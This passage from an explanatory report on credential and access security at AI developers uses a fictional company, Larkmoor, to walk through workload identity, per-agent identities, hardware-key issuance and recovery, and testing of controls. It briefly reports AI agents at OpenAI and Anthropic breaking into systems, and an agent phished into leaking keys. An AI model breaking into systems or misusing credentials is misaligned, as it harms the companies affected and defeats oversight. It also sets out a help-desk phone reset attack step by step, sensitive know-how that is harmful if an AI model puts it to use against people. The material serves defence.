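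Truffle Security sells software that finds leaked keys, and the total probably overstates the danger. Many of the database logins seem to belong to tutorials and side projects, and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. Still, 6,121 of the 6,802 MongoDB logins worked, which suggests owners rarely cancel a login after it leaks. *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Keys Exposed on Gitee* (Jungco, 2026) reported a similar problem on a Chinese code-sharing site, including working keys for Alibaba's cloud and for the AI company DeepSeek.

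An AI developer should search its datasets for keys before training on them or publishing them. Publishing a dataset that contains a key exposes the key to everyone who downloads the data, and a model trained on that dataset may memorise and repeat the key.

### How a job proves its identity

Workload identity replaces a job's stored secret with facts the computing platform can check directly, such as which code the job is running and on which machine.

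Suppose Larkmoor's run 212 continues training from an earlier frontier checkpoint. In the afternoon, a researcher submits it with a touch of her hardware key, and a colleague approves its code and data. Administrators register what the run may read and write. At 03:00, one of its machines crashes and restarts.

1. The machine's security chip signs a statement of which machine it is and what software it started. The issuer, a service that gives jobs their credentials, checks this against its list of cluster machines.
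2. The cluster restarts the job in a container, which separates its files and processes from those of other jobs.
3. The job asks a helper program on the same machine for an identity. It doesn't send a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and asks the container software which code that process is running and for which project. Engineers call this check attestation.
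5. If the answers match the registration for run 212, the issuer signs a certificate in that name, valid for one hour.
6. The storage system checks the certificate much as the cluster's gateway checks a laptop's, then looks up run 212. The run may read one dataset and its own checkpoints, and add new checkpoints. It can't overwrite old ones or open those of another run.
7. The service that holds the decryption keys makes the same checks and decrypts the checkpoint for the job.
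8. After half an hour, the helper gets a new certificate. Over three weeks, it does this about 1,000 times. When the run ends, the cluster deletes its registration and the renewals stop.

Two tier 4 employees signed the rule for run 212 before it started, so neither they nor any other tier 4 employee has to be available for step 7. The rule applies only to that run, and the decryption key stays inside the service. Taking a key out still requires the tier 4 procedure.

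The certificate shows only that the approved job is running on an approved machine, so the second person's approval of the job's code matters as much as the attestation. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can impersonate every job that runs there, so Larkmoor doesn't let other jobs share machines with frontier runs. In 2024 OpenAI described cluster policies that limit each container's privileges and network access, which should make it harder for one job to take over its machine.

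### SPIFFE and cloud identity federation

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming jobs and delivering their credentials. It gives each job a name that looks like a web address, here `spiffe://larkmoor.example/training/run-212`. A widely used program called SPIRE carries out the attestation and issues certificates that last an hour by default.

SPIFFE also allows signed tokens, which are easier to use with web services but less secure. A certificate is useless without the job's private key, but anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires, so SPIRE's tokens last only five minutes by default.

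SPIFFE only identifies the job, so a company still has to write the rules about what each job may read. It also has to protect the issuer's signing key, which Larkmoor does the same way it protects its certificate authority.

Cloud identity federation lets a job use a cloud company's services without storing a cloud key. Suppose Larkmoor keeps some of its public datasets in Amazon's cloud:

1. An administrator sets Amazon's cloud to trust Larkmoor's issuer and lists which jobs may use which permissions.
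2. The job gets a token from the issuer, marked for use with Amazon.
3. Amazon's sign-in service checks the token's signature, expiry time, intended recipient and job name.
4. It returns temporary credentials for those permissions, which last an hour by default.

Google and Microsoft offer similar arrangements. In each case, the administrator has to limit the job names in step 1, because trusting every job from an issuer can let in strangers. GitHub, for example, issues tokens to automated jobs in many customers' repositories. If a developer's cloud account accepted every token from GitHub, anyone could write a job that gained access.

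### One year against one hour

A thief who copies a one-year (8,760-hour) key at a random moment can use it for six months on average, unless someone notices. He can use a one-hour credential for an hour at most. The table assumes that the thief copies each credential right after the company issues it, and that the company doesn't discover the theft.

| What the thief does | One-year key | One-hour credential |
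|---|---|---|
| Finds it in a public repository a day later | 364 days | No time |
| Copies it from a log and tries it after three hours | Almost a year | No time |
| Copies it from a running job after 20 minutes | Almost a year | 40 minutes |
| Leaves malware on the job's machine | A year, even if someone removes the malware | Until someone removes the malware, plus up to an hour |
| Uses it to create an account of his own | No limit | No limit |

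In a 2026 experiment, HD Moore and other researchers at the security firm Dragos put fake secrets into nearly two million prompts and sent them to AI providers. Thieves took a couple of hundred of the fake Amazon keys, tested some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Keys that expired after an hour would have stopped anyone who took several hours to use them, but a thief who tests keys automatically could be faster.

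The thieves also tried to add their own users to the Amazon accounts so they could get back in later, as UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* describes. A job's credential should therefore never allow the job to create accounts or other credentials.

Keys that last for years can also become more powerful after they leak. For more than a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets. Some of those keys later gained access to Gemini, Google's AI service, and could expose files customers had uploaded there. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 such keys on public websites.

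Even 40 minutes is long enough to copy 300 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Larkmoor's storage system therefore accepts run 212's certificate only from the machines assigned to that run, so a thief who copies the certificate can't use it from his own computer.

### Services that accept only an API key

Some outside services, including certain experiment trackers, still require an API key. A company can move the key from the script to a vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them to approved programs. This achieves little if the job needs a stored password to open the vault, but with workload identity the job can use its certificate instead.

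It is safer never to give the job the API key. Instead, the job sends its request to a proxy, a program that checks the job's certificate, adds the API key and forwards the request. An intruder in the job can misuse the outside service while he is there, but he can't steal the key. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out a similar rule that outside organisations testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should keep API keys outside the test environment.

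The drawback of a proxy is that it holds many keys, so it needs the same protection as a vault. tl;dr sec reports that attackers have been exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a proxy for AI services, that exposes the keys for every provider connected to it.

Larkmoor finds 64 stored keys in its first search. It replaces 51 of them with workload identity and moves the other 13 into a proxy. Each of those 13 keys has a named owner and expires after 90 days.

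### Agents that use a researcher's session

A colleague who approves a training job's code knows roughly what the job will do, but an AI agent chooses its actions as it works, so nobody can review them all in advance.

The easiest way to run an agent is to start it on a researcher's laptop under her own account. The operating system treats it like any other program she has opened, so the agent can read her files, which may include saved cloud credentials. If it controls her browser, its requests carry her session token. Services can't distinguish these requests from her own, and the logs record them all under her name.

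A researcher's hardware key gives only partial protection when an agent uses her access. Suppose she touches the key to run code on a frontier checkpoint and the permission lasts 60 seconds. She might perform three privileged actions in that time, but an agent that sends ten requests a second could attempt 600. The agent can also trigger a prompt itself, and she may touch the key because she assumes the task requires it.

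Agents can leak credentials even when no attacker is involved. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, counted nearly 29 million newly exposed secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, up 34% from 2024. Code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the rate of those that people wrote alone, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). The assistants may not be the only cause, because people who use them may also write more code that needs API keys.

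TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* summarises a 2026 case in which an AI coding agent put a credential in a public repository. The credential belonged to Together AI, which runs models for other companies. An outsider used the credential to download stored prompt samples, then tried out secrets he found in them.

An attacker can also trick an agent into revealing a secret. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that in tests by Itay Yashar of the security firm Varonis, an agent called OpenClaw leaked fake Amazon keys when phished. An agent that can read an API key lacks the protection against phishing that FIDO2 gives people.

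### A separate identity for each agent

Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommend treating agents like privileged insiders, with only the access they need and short-lived credentials. In practice, this means giving each agent its own identity:

1. The researcher describes the task, chooses a project and a time limit, and touches her key.
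2. The issuer registers a new identity, agent 5531, and records that it is working for her.
3. The agent starts in its own container on the cluster, where it can't reach her files, browser or SSH keys.
4. It gets a one-hour credential in the same way as a training job. The helper renews this until the time limit.
5. When the agent requests a file, the storage system checks that both the task and the researcher's own rights allow it. If she loses access to the project, so does the agent.
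6. The log records both names. An extension to OAuth called token exchange provides a standard way to include them in one token.
7. When the task ends, the issuer deletes the identity.

If something goes wrong, Larkmoor can shut down agent 5531 without locking the researcher out. Investigators can also tell which requests she made herself. Anthropic's planned search of development records is meant to cover "insiders (both human and AI)", which would be hard if the two shared an account.

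For some actions, the researcher has to approve the agent's request with a touch. The service refuses the request at first and sends it to her as a step-up authentication. She reads it on a device that the agent doesn't control and either approves that one action or rejects it.

| What the agent wants to do | What Larkmoor requires |
|---|---|
| Read training code, run tests or query results | No touch |
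| Start a small experiment | No touch, within a limit on computing time |
| Run code on a frontier checkpoint | The researcher's touch, once for a listed batch |
| Export a private dataset, or change data or code for a frontier run | The researcher's touch and another person's approval |
| Publish code or send files outside the company | The researcher's touch |
| Copy full weights, release a decryption key, change access rules or disable a log | Refused, because a person has to make the request |
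| Create an account or a credential | Refused |

The second approver has to be someone other than the researcher and her agents. Otherwise she could propose a change and have one of her agents approve it, and an attacker who controlled her account could do the same.

Too many requests would again lead people to approve prompts without thinking. If a Larkmoor researcher ran five agents and each asked for four touches a day, the researcher would get 20 requests a day. Larkmoor therefore reviews any task for which an agent regularly requests more than one touch. Usually the agent can do the work with a smaller model or through the interface that doesn't return weights. An agent that needs approval overnight waits until morning.

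A separate identity limits what an agent can do with its own credential, but it doesn't prevent the agent from finding and using someone else's. If the overnight script with the one-year storage key were still in the repository, every agent that could read the code could use that key to read the weights.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in August 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI tightened security in its research clusters. On 7 August it announced stricter controls for its more capable models, including stronger protection and encryption for weights and restricted access to networks and tools. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also states that the company paused the internal work on Astra, one of its models, that didn't yet meet these requirements.

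On 18 August OpenAI gave more detail. It had reduced standing privileges, the change that most directly concerns credentials, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Removing those services can matter too, because a service that works for many jobs often has access to all their files. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model, and it designed its network controls so that breaking into one job doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. A credential stolen inside such a job would be harder to send out or use elsewhere.

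On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. SPIFFE certificates serve this purpose, although Anthropic doesn't name the technology it uses. The company began this work in April and finished most of it before disclosing its own agents' break-ins in July.

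Neither company has published how long its jobs' credentials last. Their lifetime affects how well OpenAI's new monitoring can limit a theft. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A job could therefore keep running for an hour after detection. If an intruder had copied a one-hour credential that the job renewed just before the pause, they could use it for almost another hour. In two hours, they could copy 900 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection if the network controls let the data out. When Larkmoor pauses a job, its storage system immediately stops accepting the job's credentials, including unexpired ones.

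## Issuing keys, replacing lost ones and recovering accounts

The cluster can replace a training job's credential every hour because it rechecks the job each time, but a person may use the same hardware key for years. Every sign-in with that key depends on the company having given it to the right person. An attacker who can't defeat the key may try to obtain one, either by getting hired under a false name or by convincing the help desk that he is an employee who has lost a key.

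### The first day

Larkmoor issues keys in person, at a desk run by its security team. For a new researcher the steps are:

1. **Verify the person.** A member of the security team checks her passport, reads its chip and compares her face with the photograph stored there. The manager who interviewed her comes to the desk and confirms that she is the same person.
2. **Hand over two keys.** They come from sealed stock that Larkmoor bought directly from the manufacturer.
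3. **Register both under supervision.** The desk gives her a temporary code that works once, within 30 minutes, on the desk's own computer. She signs in with it, sets a PIN on each key and registers both, along with the passkey on her laptop. She then signs in with each key in turn, because otherwise she might discover a faulty spare only on the day she needs it.
4. **Remove weaker methods.** The desk deletes any password or phone number that came with the new account, then checks that no other sign-in method remains.
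5. **Record the serial numbers.** The record also names the employee who supervised.
6. **Revoke on departure.** When she leaves, Larkmoor deletes both registrations, whether or not she returns the keys.

In step 3, the identity provider checks that each key is an approved model, using the manufacturers' certificates listed in the FIDO Alliance's Metadata Service. Beyond Identity's *Secure Work Release Notes August 8 2026* (2026) describes a sign-in product that uses the service to check the information a key sends about its hardware.

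This check normally reveals only the security key's model, because manufacturers share one attestation key among many thousands of devices to protect owners' privacy. Someone therefore has to copy the serial number from the case. With that record, the desk can tell which of the researcher's two registrations to delete if she loses a key, and Larkmoor can find out who has the affected keys if the manufacturer announces a flaw.

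After the first day, nobody can add a key from their own laptop, so an intruder with a copied session can't register his own key and keep access after the session ends. The desk also needs protection, because anyone who controls it can impersonate any employee. Two people must sign each registration with their own keys, and for a dedicated tier 4 key both must belong to tier 4.

### Hired under a false name

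In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise phishing, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews, and he passed the background check because he was using an American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 sent him a laptop, which began loading malware as soon as he received it. The security team cut it off about 25 minutes after the first alert, and the company says he reached none of its data.

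Workers like him often have laptops sent to an accomplice in the United States, who keeps them running so that the workers can control them from abroad. According to the US Department of Justice, investigators seized more than 90 laptops from the Arizona home of one accomplice, Christina Chapman. She helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies and earn more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

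Mailing a hardware key to that house would have achieved little, because Chapman could have plugged it in and touched it whenever a worker asked.

If new employees have to collect their keys in person, the worker must either travel or send someone who resembles the face in the interviews. NIST's highest grade of identity proofing, IAL3, similarly requires a trained agent to meet the applicant on site. Travel for all 60 of Larkmoor's new employees each year would cost $90,000, assuming $1,500 each. A company training a frontier model can afford that, but the requirement slows remote hiring.

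Meeting the person doesn't help if a genuine citizen takes the job and lets someone else do it. Minh Vong, a Maryland man, showed an employer his own passport and driving licence on a video call, then installed software that let a man in China work through his company laptop. He got jobs at at least 13 companies and pleaded guilty in 2025. He would have passed Larkmoor's passport check too. Blocking remote-control software would have been more useful, and so would regular days in the office, where colleagues would notice if he couldn't discuss his work.

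*AI Security Priorities* lists vetting people with access to sensitive AI as an area for cooperation between governments and companies, though its experts did not rate it among the ten most important areas. Governments are better placed than employers to discover that someone with a genuine passport works for a foreign intelligence service.

### A reset by telephone

An attacker doesn't need a job at the company if its help desk will reset an account over the phone. Against a company that uses only hardware keys, the attack might go like this:

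1. The attacker finds an administrator's name and job title on LinkedIn.
2. He phones the help desk as that administrator. He has lost his bag, he explains, and a training run is failing.
3. The help desk asks for his employee number and date of birth, which he has bought from an earlier data breach.
4. The help desk deletes the administrator's keys and reads out a temporary code.
5. The attacker signs in with the code and registers a key of his own.

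From then on, the attacker passes every phishing-resistant check, and the log shows only an administrator with a new key.

In August 2023 Okta warned that callers had persuaded help desks at several American customers to reset every authentication factor on highly privileged accounts. Some of the intruders then connected a second identity provider, which let them sign in as other employees. In September attackers broke into the casino company MGM Resorts, and Okta's security chief confirmed that MGM was among the customers this campaign had hit.

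Digital room keys and slot machines stopped working at MGM's hotels, and the company took about ten days to restore normal service. In October MGM told regulators that the attack had reduced its earnings by about $100 million and had cost up to $10 million more in expenses such as consultants and legal fees. The attackers also took customers' personal details, including some passport and Social Security numbers.

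MGM hasn't published an account of the call. The often-repeated claim that it lasted ten minutes came from researchers relaying the attackers' boasts, so it is doubtful. The method is better established, because Okta had described it before MGM announced the break-in.

Help-desk staff make this mistake partly because they take many calls from people who really have locked themselves out, and because managers often judge them by how fast they solve each problem. More training may help, but it is safer to remove their ability to reset an account over the phone.

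### What happens when someone loses a key

Larkmoor can be strict about recovery because its staff rarely need it. If each of its 400 employees had one key, and we assume 3% of keys are lost each year, 12 people a year would lose their only key. With two keys, a person who loses one signs in with the other until the desk replaces the lost one. If that takes three days and losses are independent, fewer than one employee per century would lose both keys.

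Someone who keeps both keys in the same bag loses both if it is stolen, so Larkmoor asks people to keep the spare somewhere else. Google's *Guard against targeted attacks*, a guide for administrators, also requires a backup for staff who join Google's Advanced Protection Program, but it accepts a recovery phone number and email address instead of a second key. Larkmoor does not accept these because an attacker could take over either one.

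| What the employee has lost | How she proves who she is | Wait | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | Signs in with the other and collects a replacement at the desk | None | Unchanged |
| Every sign-in method, near an office | Passport check at the desk, and confirmation from her manager | One full working day | Tier 1 for a week, then her usual tier |
| Every sign-in method, while travelling | Video call with her manager and a colleague | One full working day | Email and calendar until she visits the desk |
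| A dedicated tier 4 key | Passport check in front of two tier 4 members and the head of security | Three working days | No tier 4 actions for two weeks |

The desk phones her manager on the number in the company directory, never on one that the caller supplies. Even with this check, a video call is weaker evidence of identity than meeting in person. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video conference in which the other participants were deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of real colleagues. Larkmoor therefore restores very little access to an employee who is travelling.

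During the wait, Larkmoor notifies the employee by phone, text message and personal email, and tells her whole team. Text messages are unsafe for signing in but adequate as a warning, because an attacker would have to block every notice to keep her from finding out. Larkmoor measures the wait in working days because a 48-hour wait starting at 18:00 on Friday would end on Sunday evening, before most people are back at work.

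The week of reduced access limits the damage if an impostor passes every check. It also makes a genuine researcher lose most of a week's work, which would be hard to justify if recoveries were common.

### OpenAI's strict recovery for customers

OpenAI can't check the passports of its millions of users in person. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional setting that instead makes users responsible for recovering their own accounts. The setting protects personal accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An intruder who took over such an account could read the user's conversations and use the models available to that user, but could not download the models' weights. The setting therefore doesn't protect OpenAI's training artefacts. A developer also can't use it for its own staff, because it excludes enterprise-managed accounts.

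According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, a user needs two sign-in methods, either passkeys or security keys, and at least one must work across devices. She also saves a set of recovery keys, which are codes that each work once. OpenAI then switches off:

- passwords
- sign-in codes sent by email or text message
- recovery by email or text message
- resets by its support staff, who may explain the options but cannot add or remove a sign-in method.

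A user who loses both sign-in methods must enter a recovery key and wait 48 hours for OpenAI to unlock the account. If she has also lost her recovery keys, she may lose the account permanently. Support staff can't reset her access, so an attacker gains nothing by calling them and impersonating her.

The 48-hour wait gives the user time to react if someone else has found one of her recovery keys, provided she learns about it. OpenAI emails her about logins, but its instructions don't mention an alert when recovery begins. The setting is also easy to undo. Switching it off restores the password, emailed codes and email recovery, and OpenAI says only that the user "may be asked" to sign in securely first. A developer that copied this design should always require a hardware key to switch the setting off.

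For some users the setting is compulsory. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which vetted security researchers get models that refuse fewer requests. The requirement became stricter in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Launched the setting as an option and announced the June rule |
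| 1 June | Required it for individual members who use the most capable and permissive models |
| By 12 July | Announced that individual members would need a passkey held in hardware |
| 10 August | Confirmed the hardware rule for every individual account in Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders |
| 1 September | Began to enforce the hardware rule |

The July date comes from Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, and the August announcement from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). When the June rule took effect, organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing. OpenAI then relies on the attestation being accurate and on the organisation's help desk handling resets carefully.

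The programme also has to verify applicants' identities correctly at first registration. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the company Persona checks applicants' government identity documents for OpenAI, and that the key protects the account at later sign-ins. Someone with a convincing stolen identity might pass that check, as the KnowBe4 engineer passed his, and the hardware key would then protect the impostor's account. OpenAI also monitors how members use the models, which may catch an impostor who passed the identity check.

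### Forrester's objections

The research firm Forrester objects to compulsory hardware keys on three grounds in *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*.

The first problem is automation. If each of a program's requests to a model required a touch of the key, someone would have to stay nearby, and an urgent job could fail while that person was away. If one touch covers many requests, a thief can steal the session between touches. This weakness affects any service that issues session tokens, although Forrester calls it unique to OpenAI's case. OpenAI shortens enrolled users' sessions to reduce the risk.

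Forrester also expects higher costs, because someone has to ship keys, replace lost ones and help people whose phones don't accept them. It adds that users with limited dexterity or poor sight may struggle with a small device, and that people in countries where the keys are hard to buy could lose access to the most advanced models.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied directly. Some arrangements made by OpenAI and by Yubico, which makes the keys and profits from each sale, reduce the problems. OpenAI accepts any compatible key, and Yubico's discounted pair includes one that works with a phone by touch. Yubico (2026) extended the offer to ten more countries on 1 September, including Egypt, Japan and Mexico, after OpenAI had offered it in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. India and Brazil are not among the ten, and a discount doesn't help someone whose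 country blocks the import. OpenAI also excludes some people deliberately, since the FIDO Alliance reports that it was tightening restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions at the same time.

Forrester suggests combining passkeys that software ties to one device, a password manager that syncs them, and continuous checks on the user's behaviour. A passkey tied to one device cannot also be synced, so Forrester is in effect suggesting synced passkeys, which have the weakness that Larkmoor avoids above tier 1.

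These objections are stronger for OpenAI's customers than for an AI developer's employees. Larkmoor's programs use workload identity, so they don't need anyone to touch a key. Larkmoor buys the keys itself and hands them to employees at the desk. It can supply a key with a fingerprint reader to anyone who finds a PIN hard to type.

### Accounts for when the identity provider is down

Strict recovery rules make a sign-in system failure harder to repair. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres for about six hours. The failure also disabled many of the internal tools engineers needed to fix it, so the company sent people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

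An emergency account, which engineers often call a break-glass account, still works in such a situation. Larkmoor needs two kinds. The first is an account inside the identity provider, which an administrator can use to reverse a mistaken access rule that has shut everyone out. Microsoft advises its customers to keep at least two of these accounts. If the identity provider itself fails, those accounts fail with it, so engineers also need local accounts on the cluster gateway and the other machines they have to repair.

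Larkmoor protects the emergency accounts as follows:

- Each account inside the identity provider has two hardware keys of its own, stored in separate buildings. The gateway checks a local account's hardware key itself, without contacting any other system.
- Two people have to open the safe together. The safe and the room have mechanical locks, in case the badge system has failed too.
- Any sign-in alerts the whole security team through a service outside Larkmoor's network.
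- The accounts can restart systems and reverse changes to access rules. They can't decrypt weights.
- After each use, the team replaces the keys and reviews what the account did.

If the identity provider fails, engineers usually have a few hours before they need the local accounts. Someone who got her SSH certificate at 09:00 can still connect to the cluster until 17:00, even if the provider fails at 10:00. Training runs continue because their credentials come from a separate issuer. Larkmoor simulates an outage every three months, partly to check that both keys still work and that the people on duty know where to find them.

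### Leavers and the stock of keys

When someone leaves, the order of the work matters. Larkmoor ends her tier 3 and tier 4 permissions on the day she gives notice, since she may still need email for a month but rarely needs to copy a checkpoint. On her last day, the security team:

1. disables her account and ends her open sessions
2. deletes the registrations of both keys and her laptop passkey
3. revokes her laptop's certificate, her SSH certificate and her badge
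4. stops her AI agents and gives any program she owned a new owner
5. replaces every shared emergency credential that she could have seen.

Companies easily forget the last two steps because the credentials aren't in her name. Collecting her hardware keys is less urgent, since an unregistered key gives no access at Larkmoor. If the company dismisses her, it completes the list while her manager is telling her.

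Larkmoor's original plan for 304 keys gave none to people who work only in tier 1. After writing its recovery rules, the company decides to give all 400 employees two keys each, so that an accountant who loses her phone and laptop can still sign in without a reset. That takes 800 keys, or $48,000 at $60 each. This total excludes the 24 dedicated keys for tier 4, which stay in a safe and seldom go missing.

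At a 3% annual loss rate, Larkmoor replaces 24 of the 800 keys a year, about one every two weeks, for $1,440. If 60 people join each year and Larkmoor doesn't reissue returned keys, new employees need another 120, for a total of 144 keys a year. The desk would hand out about 17 keys during a six-week delivery time, so a reserve of 40 leaves room for a delayed order or a busy month of hiring.

That reserve would not be enough if researchers found another flaw like EUCLEAK in the key model everyone carries. Replacing all 800 keys at 20 minutes per person would take 133 hours at the desk. Larkmoor therefore gives each person keys of two models, with chips from different manufacturers. If one model proves unsafe, the company can block it the same day, and everyone can still sign in with the other.

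## Testing the controls and judging a developer's claims

Larkmoor now has rules for every tier, but they take effect only through settings in dozens of systems, and people often change those settings. An engineer might exempt an old tool, or set up a test server and forget about it. An internal reviewer therefore has to test the controls as well as read the policy, and should be someone who didn't build them.

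### The old test account at Microsoft

In January 2024 Microsoft detected an intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state group that MITRE calls APT29 and links to the SolarWinds campaign. Microsoft sells MFA to other companies, and its own researchers had estimated the year before that MFA reduced break-ins by 99%. Microsoft (2024) explains how the group got in:

1. The group tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts, a technique called password spraying. It made few attempts and sent them through networks of home internet connections, so they were hard to spot or block.
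2. One password worked, on an old account in a test tenant, a separate directory of users in Microsoft's cloud. The account had no MFA.
3. The group then found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
4. It created more OAuth applications, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate systems.
5. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that can open mailboxes.

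The intruders accessed the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024). Valence's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call for SaaS Security* (2024) reports that they also accessed the email of cybersecurity and legal staff and took some messages and attachments.

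Microsoft says company policy would require the same team to turn on MFA if it set up the test tenant today, but the policy came too late for the old tenant. MFA would probably have stopped the password attack, but the test application's access was at least as serious a mistake. Applications don't sign in with MFA, so a count of users with MFA would not have included this application. Microsoft advises its customers to audit the privileges of every identity, including programs, and to look most closely at identities that nobody recognises or uses.

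### Why 99% coverage can mislead

Many companies measure sign-in security by the percentage of users who have a strong method. Suppose Larkmoor's dashboard shows that 99% of its 400 staff have hardware keys and can't sign in with a password or code. The other four have exemptions that let them use app codes, which Larkmoor thought it had turned off for everyone.

The dashboard leaves out programs. Larkmoor's earlier search of its code found 64 stored keys. A reviewer now gets a list from each system of every credential it accepts, and finds another 200 service credentials (passwords, keys and tokens for programs) that nobody has reviewed. If the dashboard counted them, coverage would be 396 out of 600, or 66%.

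Suppose, purely for illustration, that each unprotected credential has a 1% chance per year of being obtained and used by an attacker. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 4% for the four staff accounts and 87% for the 200 service credentials. Even if each service credential were one-tenth as likely to be compromised as a staff account, the chance of losing at least one would be 18%.

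Including programs in the percentage doesn't fix it, because every credential still counts equally. The reviewer traces the 200 service credentials and finds that 171 reach nothing sensitive, 26 reach training code or private data, and three can read frontier weights. Deleting those three would close every unprotected path to the weights that the reviewer has found, but would raise Larkmoor's coverage only from 66% to 66.3%. Ending the exemptions of three office workers instead would raise staff coverage to 99.75% but leave all three paths open.

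Larkmoor's security team therefore reports a list of unprotected paths:

| Unprotected path | What it reaches | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token on a retired test server | Frontier checkpoints | Head of model testing | Today |
| Backup program's password | Frontier checkpoints | Head of storage | Today |
| Storage key that a former engineer created | Frontier checkpoints | None, so the head of security takes it | Today |
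| One researcher's app-code exemption | Training code and private data | Her manager | Friday |

The percentage is still useful for planning a rollout, such as working out how many more keys to buy. But an attacker needs only one open path, so managers should judge progress by whether the list gets shorter and how long each entry stays on it.

### Tracing every path to a weight file

The reviewer starts from the file and works backwards:

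1. List every copy of the weights, including backups, copies in other data centres, copies on the servers that run the model for customers, and checkpoints that researchers have uploaded to the experiment tracker.
2. List every person and program that can read each copy.
3. For each of them, list everyone who could gain the same access, for instance by editing the program's code, resetting the person's account or changing permissions.
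4. Repeat step 3 for the new names until it produces no more.
5. Record every way that each person or program can sign in.

At Larkmoor, for example, a program that tests checkpoints overnight can read the weights. Only two engineers may change its code, and both use hardware keys. But a build server installs each new version, so anyone who administers that server could install a different program under the same name. The server still has a local administrator account, protected by a password, that an engineer created before Larkmoor introduced SSO. The permissions on the checkpoint list only the test program, so a reviewer who checked only those permissions would not find the account.

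The reviewer then tests each path with a harmless file that Larkmoor stores and encrypts in the same way as a frontier checkpoint. She first opens it with an authorised account, because a refusal proves nothing if the path is broken for everyone. Then she tries an account that should fail, using the web page, the command line and direct requests to the storage service. If the web page blocks that account but the storage service doesn't, the check is in the wrong place.

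### Other checks and what failure looks like

| Check | What the reviewer does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in methods | Counts 90 days of sign-ins by method, in the logs of the identity provider and of each application | Any password or code, or an application sign-in with no matching event at the identity provider |
| Exceptions | Compares the exemptions in each system's settings with the official list | An exemption that is missing from the list, has no owner or has passed its end date |
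| Old accounts | Exports every account, including those on test systems, and compares them with the lists of staff and programs | An account that nobody claims, or one that belongs to someone who has left |
| Expired permissions | Lets a test permission expire, then tries to use it | A new request succeeds, or an open connection keeps working |
| Help desk | Has testers phone and ask for a reset | The help desk resets the account or reads out a code |

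A high rate of approved sign-ins can hide a problem. If Larkmoor's logs show 150,000 sign-ins and 149,970 used an approved method, the rate is 99.98%. But the other 30 might all come from one administrator who signs in with a password every few days. Logs also show only the methods people have used. An employee may sign in with her hardware key every morning while her account still accepts text-message codes, and an old test account may not appear in 90 days of logs. The reviewer therefore has to check the settings as well.

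For the expiry test, she opens an SSH connection and starts a large download before the permission expires. A minute after expiry, she makes a new request, repeats an old one with a token from before expiry, and checks whether the connection and the download have stopped.

The help-desk test needs approval from a senior executive and consent from the employee the tester impersonates. Nobody warns the help desk. One refusal proves little, since the tester may have reached the most careful person on the team. A desk that wrongly agrees to one call in five would still refuse five test calls in a row 33% of the time, and it would take 14 calls to bring that chance below 5%. The most reassuring result is a call in which a sympathetic employee tries to help but the software prevents it.

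### Paying testers to break in

In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack it with permission. The result depends heavily on where the testers start and what the company forbids them to do. Larkmoor has them start from several positions:

- **An employee's password.** The testers build a relay phishing page, try device codes and look for an application that still accepts something weaker than a hardware key.
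- **A researcher's session token.** They see how much they can read before a system demands a fresh touch.
- **Code inside a training job.** They try to obtain the credentials of other jobs.

The testers try to read the harmless test file, and Larkmoor records whether they succeed, how long they take and when its security team notices. If the team spots them on the second day of an attack that needs nine, the monitoring is working. The company has a serious problem if they read the file within two hours without triggering an alert, even if every employee carries two hardware keys.

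Some companies exclude phone calls, suppliers or live systems from their tests, often because they fear disruption. A clean report from a test that excludes phone calls doesn't show whether attackers could get in through help-desk resets, as they did at several of Okta's customers in 2023. Anthropic hires outside testers to simulate attacks on its protections for weights, and OpenAI lists penetration testing among its security checks. Neither company's account describes where the testers started, what was excluded or what they found.

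### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

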